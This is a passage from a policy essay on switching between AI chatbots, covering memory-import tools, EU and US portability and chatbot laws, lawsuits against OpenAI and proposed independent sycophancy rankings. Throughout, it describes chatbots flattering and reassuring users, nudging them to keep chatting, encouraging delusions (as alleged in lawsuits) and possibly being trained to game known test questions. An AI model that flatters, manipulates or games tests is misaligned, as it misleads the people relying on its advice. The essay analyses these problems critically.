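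To use such a tool, a user pastes a prompt from the new company into her old chatbot. The old chatbot lists what it remembers about her, and she pastes that list into the new chatbot. The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* covers her job, family, projects and preferred tone, and any corrections she has made to the chatbot's behaviour. Claude stores the list as separate entries that she can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so it might not remember her divorce, for example.

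Gemini users can also upload full conversations from ChatGPT or Claude, in files of up to 5 gigabytes, and continue them in Gemini, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

None of these tools transfers the old chatbot's personality. The Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes data transfers, argues in *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) that a model's training probably shapes the experience far more than a user's own data does. Companies treat that training as a trade secret. Import tools therefore help least when attachment to a personality is the main obstacle to switching. A programmer can move his preferences to Claude and lose little, but an import tool can't recreate GPT-4o for someone who misses it.

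A transferred history could also make the new chatbot better at flattery. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that the first conversation will feel "like your hundredth". Someone who told ChatGPT to criticise her drafts harshly benefits from bringing that instruction along. But if her old chats show that she usually wants reassurance, the new chatbot can offer it from the first day.

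The strongest objection to portable histories is the risk to privacy. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that people can't easily choose which conversations to transfer, and that the new company's terms apply to whatever they bring. Google says on its help page that it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. A downloaded archive is itself dangerous for someone who might have to hand over their phone at a checkpoint.

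The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that addresses part of this. It runs on the user's device, flags chats that may be sensitive, and lets the user remove them before uploading the rest. Users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one, so few people are likely to filter their chats this way unless chatbot companies build a similar feature into their import tools.

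### Portability and default rules

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already lets people download the data they have provided to a company and, where technically feasible, have it sent directly to another. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) finds that downloads are common but direct transfers are still rare. The organisation's *Open infrastructure* reports that it has published a common format for exported AI conversations. A format is not enough, though, because poor usability and a lack of trust between services are also barriers, according to *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026).

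*Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, January 2026) suggested that the EU could require dominant chatbots to provide complete, machine-readable exports. Rivals' import tools have since met part of that need. But the tools that import memories rely on the old chatbot to list accurately what it remembers about the user, and its owner has no commercial reason to make that list complete. A legal duty would be most useful if companies began to obstruct exports.

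The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, goes further than privacy law, but only for designated services. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts seven companies and 23 services, including Android, Google Search and Instagram, but no chatbot. ICLE explains that the law covers a standalone chatbot only if it fits an existing category, such as search engine or virtual assistant. In April 2026 the Commission decided not to add a category for generative AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*.

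The European Commission may still designate some chatbots as virtual assistants. Its *DMA Review* also describes proceedings on how Google should let rival AI services work with its products, and talks with the large platforms about making defaults easy to change. These efforts could matter more than portable chat histories for people who use whatever chatbot came with their phone.

In the United States, Utah's Digital Choice Act requires social media services to offer data portability but doesn't cover chatbots. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta barred Google in 2025 from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, although Google may still pay for placement.

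Letting consumers choose their default chatbot could strengthen the market leader. Most consumers who are offered a choice pick ChatGPT, so a choice screen on Android phones might move people from Gemini to ChatGPT. They would be less locked in, but they couldn't tell from a list of brand names which chatbot flatters least.

### Evidence from other markets

Viard found that prices fell once businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company, which is the best evidence that easier switching helps captive customers. But phone service has no personality for a company to tune, so the study can't show how easier switching would affect flattery by chatbots. A chatbot's memory of a user may also be incomplete after it is moved to a competitor, whereas a transferred phone number works exactly as it did before.

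The Digital Markets Act provides some evidence from consumer products. The Commission reports that small browsers and search engines such as Ecosia and DuckDuckGo gained users after choice screens appeared, that about 40 outside developers use the new data-transfer tools, and that many people refuse to let large platforms combine their data. These are gains in choice and privacy, but they don't show whether Instagram became less compulsive for Europeans who can now take their posts elsewhere.

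Google's staggered launch of its import tools could test whether stored history keeps people from switching chatbots. At first, Google offered the tools in the United States but not in the EU, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It has since announced them for British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. If stored history does keep people from switching, Americans should have left ChatGPT for Gemini faster than similar Germans after March 2026. But if OpenAI offers the same chatbot in both countries, the comparison can't show how easier switching affects ChatGPT's personality.

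The timing of OpenAI's changes is also weak evidence that easier switching reduces engagement tuning. OpenAI cut ChatGPT's teasing follow-up offers in the same month that Google launched its import tools, but users' complaints are a simpler explanation.

### Laws and lawsuits about chatbot design

Rules about how companies run their chatbots don't depend on users switching to a competitor. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users of any age, every three hours, that they aren't talking to a person.

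These reminders may interrupt a long conversation, but they don't affect what the chatbot says in the three hours between them. It could still praise a weak business plan, for example. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision.

The strongest objection to such a provision is that good chatbots also encourage use. A tutor that asks whether a student wants another problem would be hard to distinguish legally from an app that won't let him stop. A narrower rule could bar chatbots from trying to keep users who say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues have already shown how to test for this, and users would lose little under such a rule. It would also cover hints that the chatbot has one more thing to say. Easier switching would do little to prevent these hints, since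 they give users no obvious reason to switch.

The EU takes a broader approach. Its AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Everyday flattery would rarely meet that test. On 31 August 2026 the Commission also brought ChatGPT's search function under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, a law on online content and risks. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI must comply by the end of December.

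However, Stan (2026) notes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversations. An auditor might therefore examine which websites about divorce ChatGPT recommends, but not whether it always takes the user's side against her husband.

American states are also using existing law. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

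Damages could easily exceed what OpenAI gains from flattering free users. In the model, slightly more flattery was worth less than 2 cents a month per free user at ChatGPT's current advertising revenue. Across 1.2 billion weekly users, that is less than $300 million a year, whereas Amazon paid $2.5 billion in its settlement over Prime. Liability may already have contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o.

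But lawsuits are a crude way to control how a chatbot talks to people. They come after the harm, and they concern deaths and breakdowns more than slightly distorted everyday advice. Someone who made a bad career move after months of encouragement from ChatGPT would struggle to prove that it had caused the decision. A company worried about lawsuits might also make its chatbot refuse personal questions it could have answered well.

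### Independent tests of flattery and manipulation

If people stay with flattering chatbots because they don't notice the flattery, independent tests for it should help more than import tools. Tech and Social Cohesion mentions two tests of related qualities: ImpactBench, which measures how models affect people's well-being, and KORA, which ranks models on child safety. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models suggests that a similar ranking for sycophancy would be feasible.

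A useful ranking would have to be based on tests of the products people use, including the companies' system prompts, which Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison left out. A tester could open ordinary accounts, turn memory on, and describe the same quarrels and business plans to each chatbot over a month. Companies might still train their chatbots to do well on known questions, so the tester would have to keep changing the questions.

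The strongest objection is that some people would use the ranking to find more flattery, since many in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the flattering chatbot. The ranking would still help people who want honest advice but can't tell whether they are getting it, as well as parents and schools choosing for someone else. It could also embarrass a company before its users noticed a problem.

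In the card data, some subscribers switch when a rival releases a new model, which gives some reason to hope that they would also switch for a better sycophancy score. If they did, companies would have a reason to compete on honesty, and import tools would strengthen it by making switching easier. If scores didn't affect which chatbot people chose, even where they could easily move their histories, that would suggest that users like the flattery or don't mind it enough to leave.
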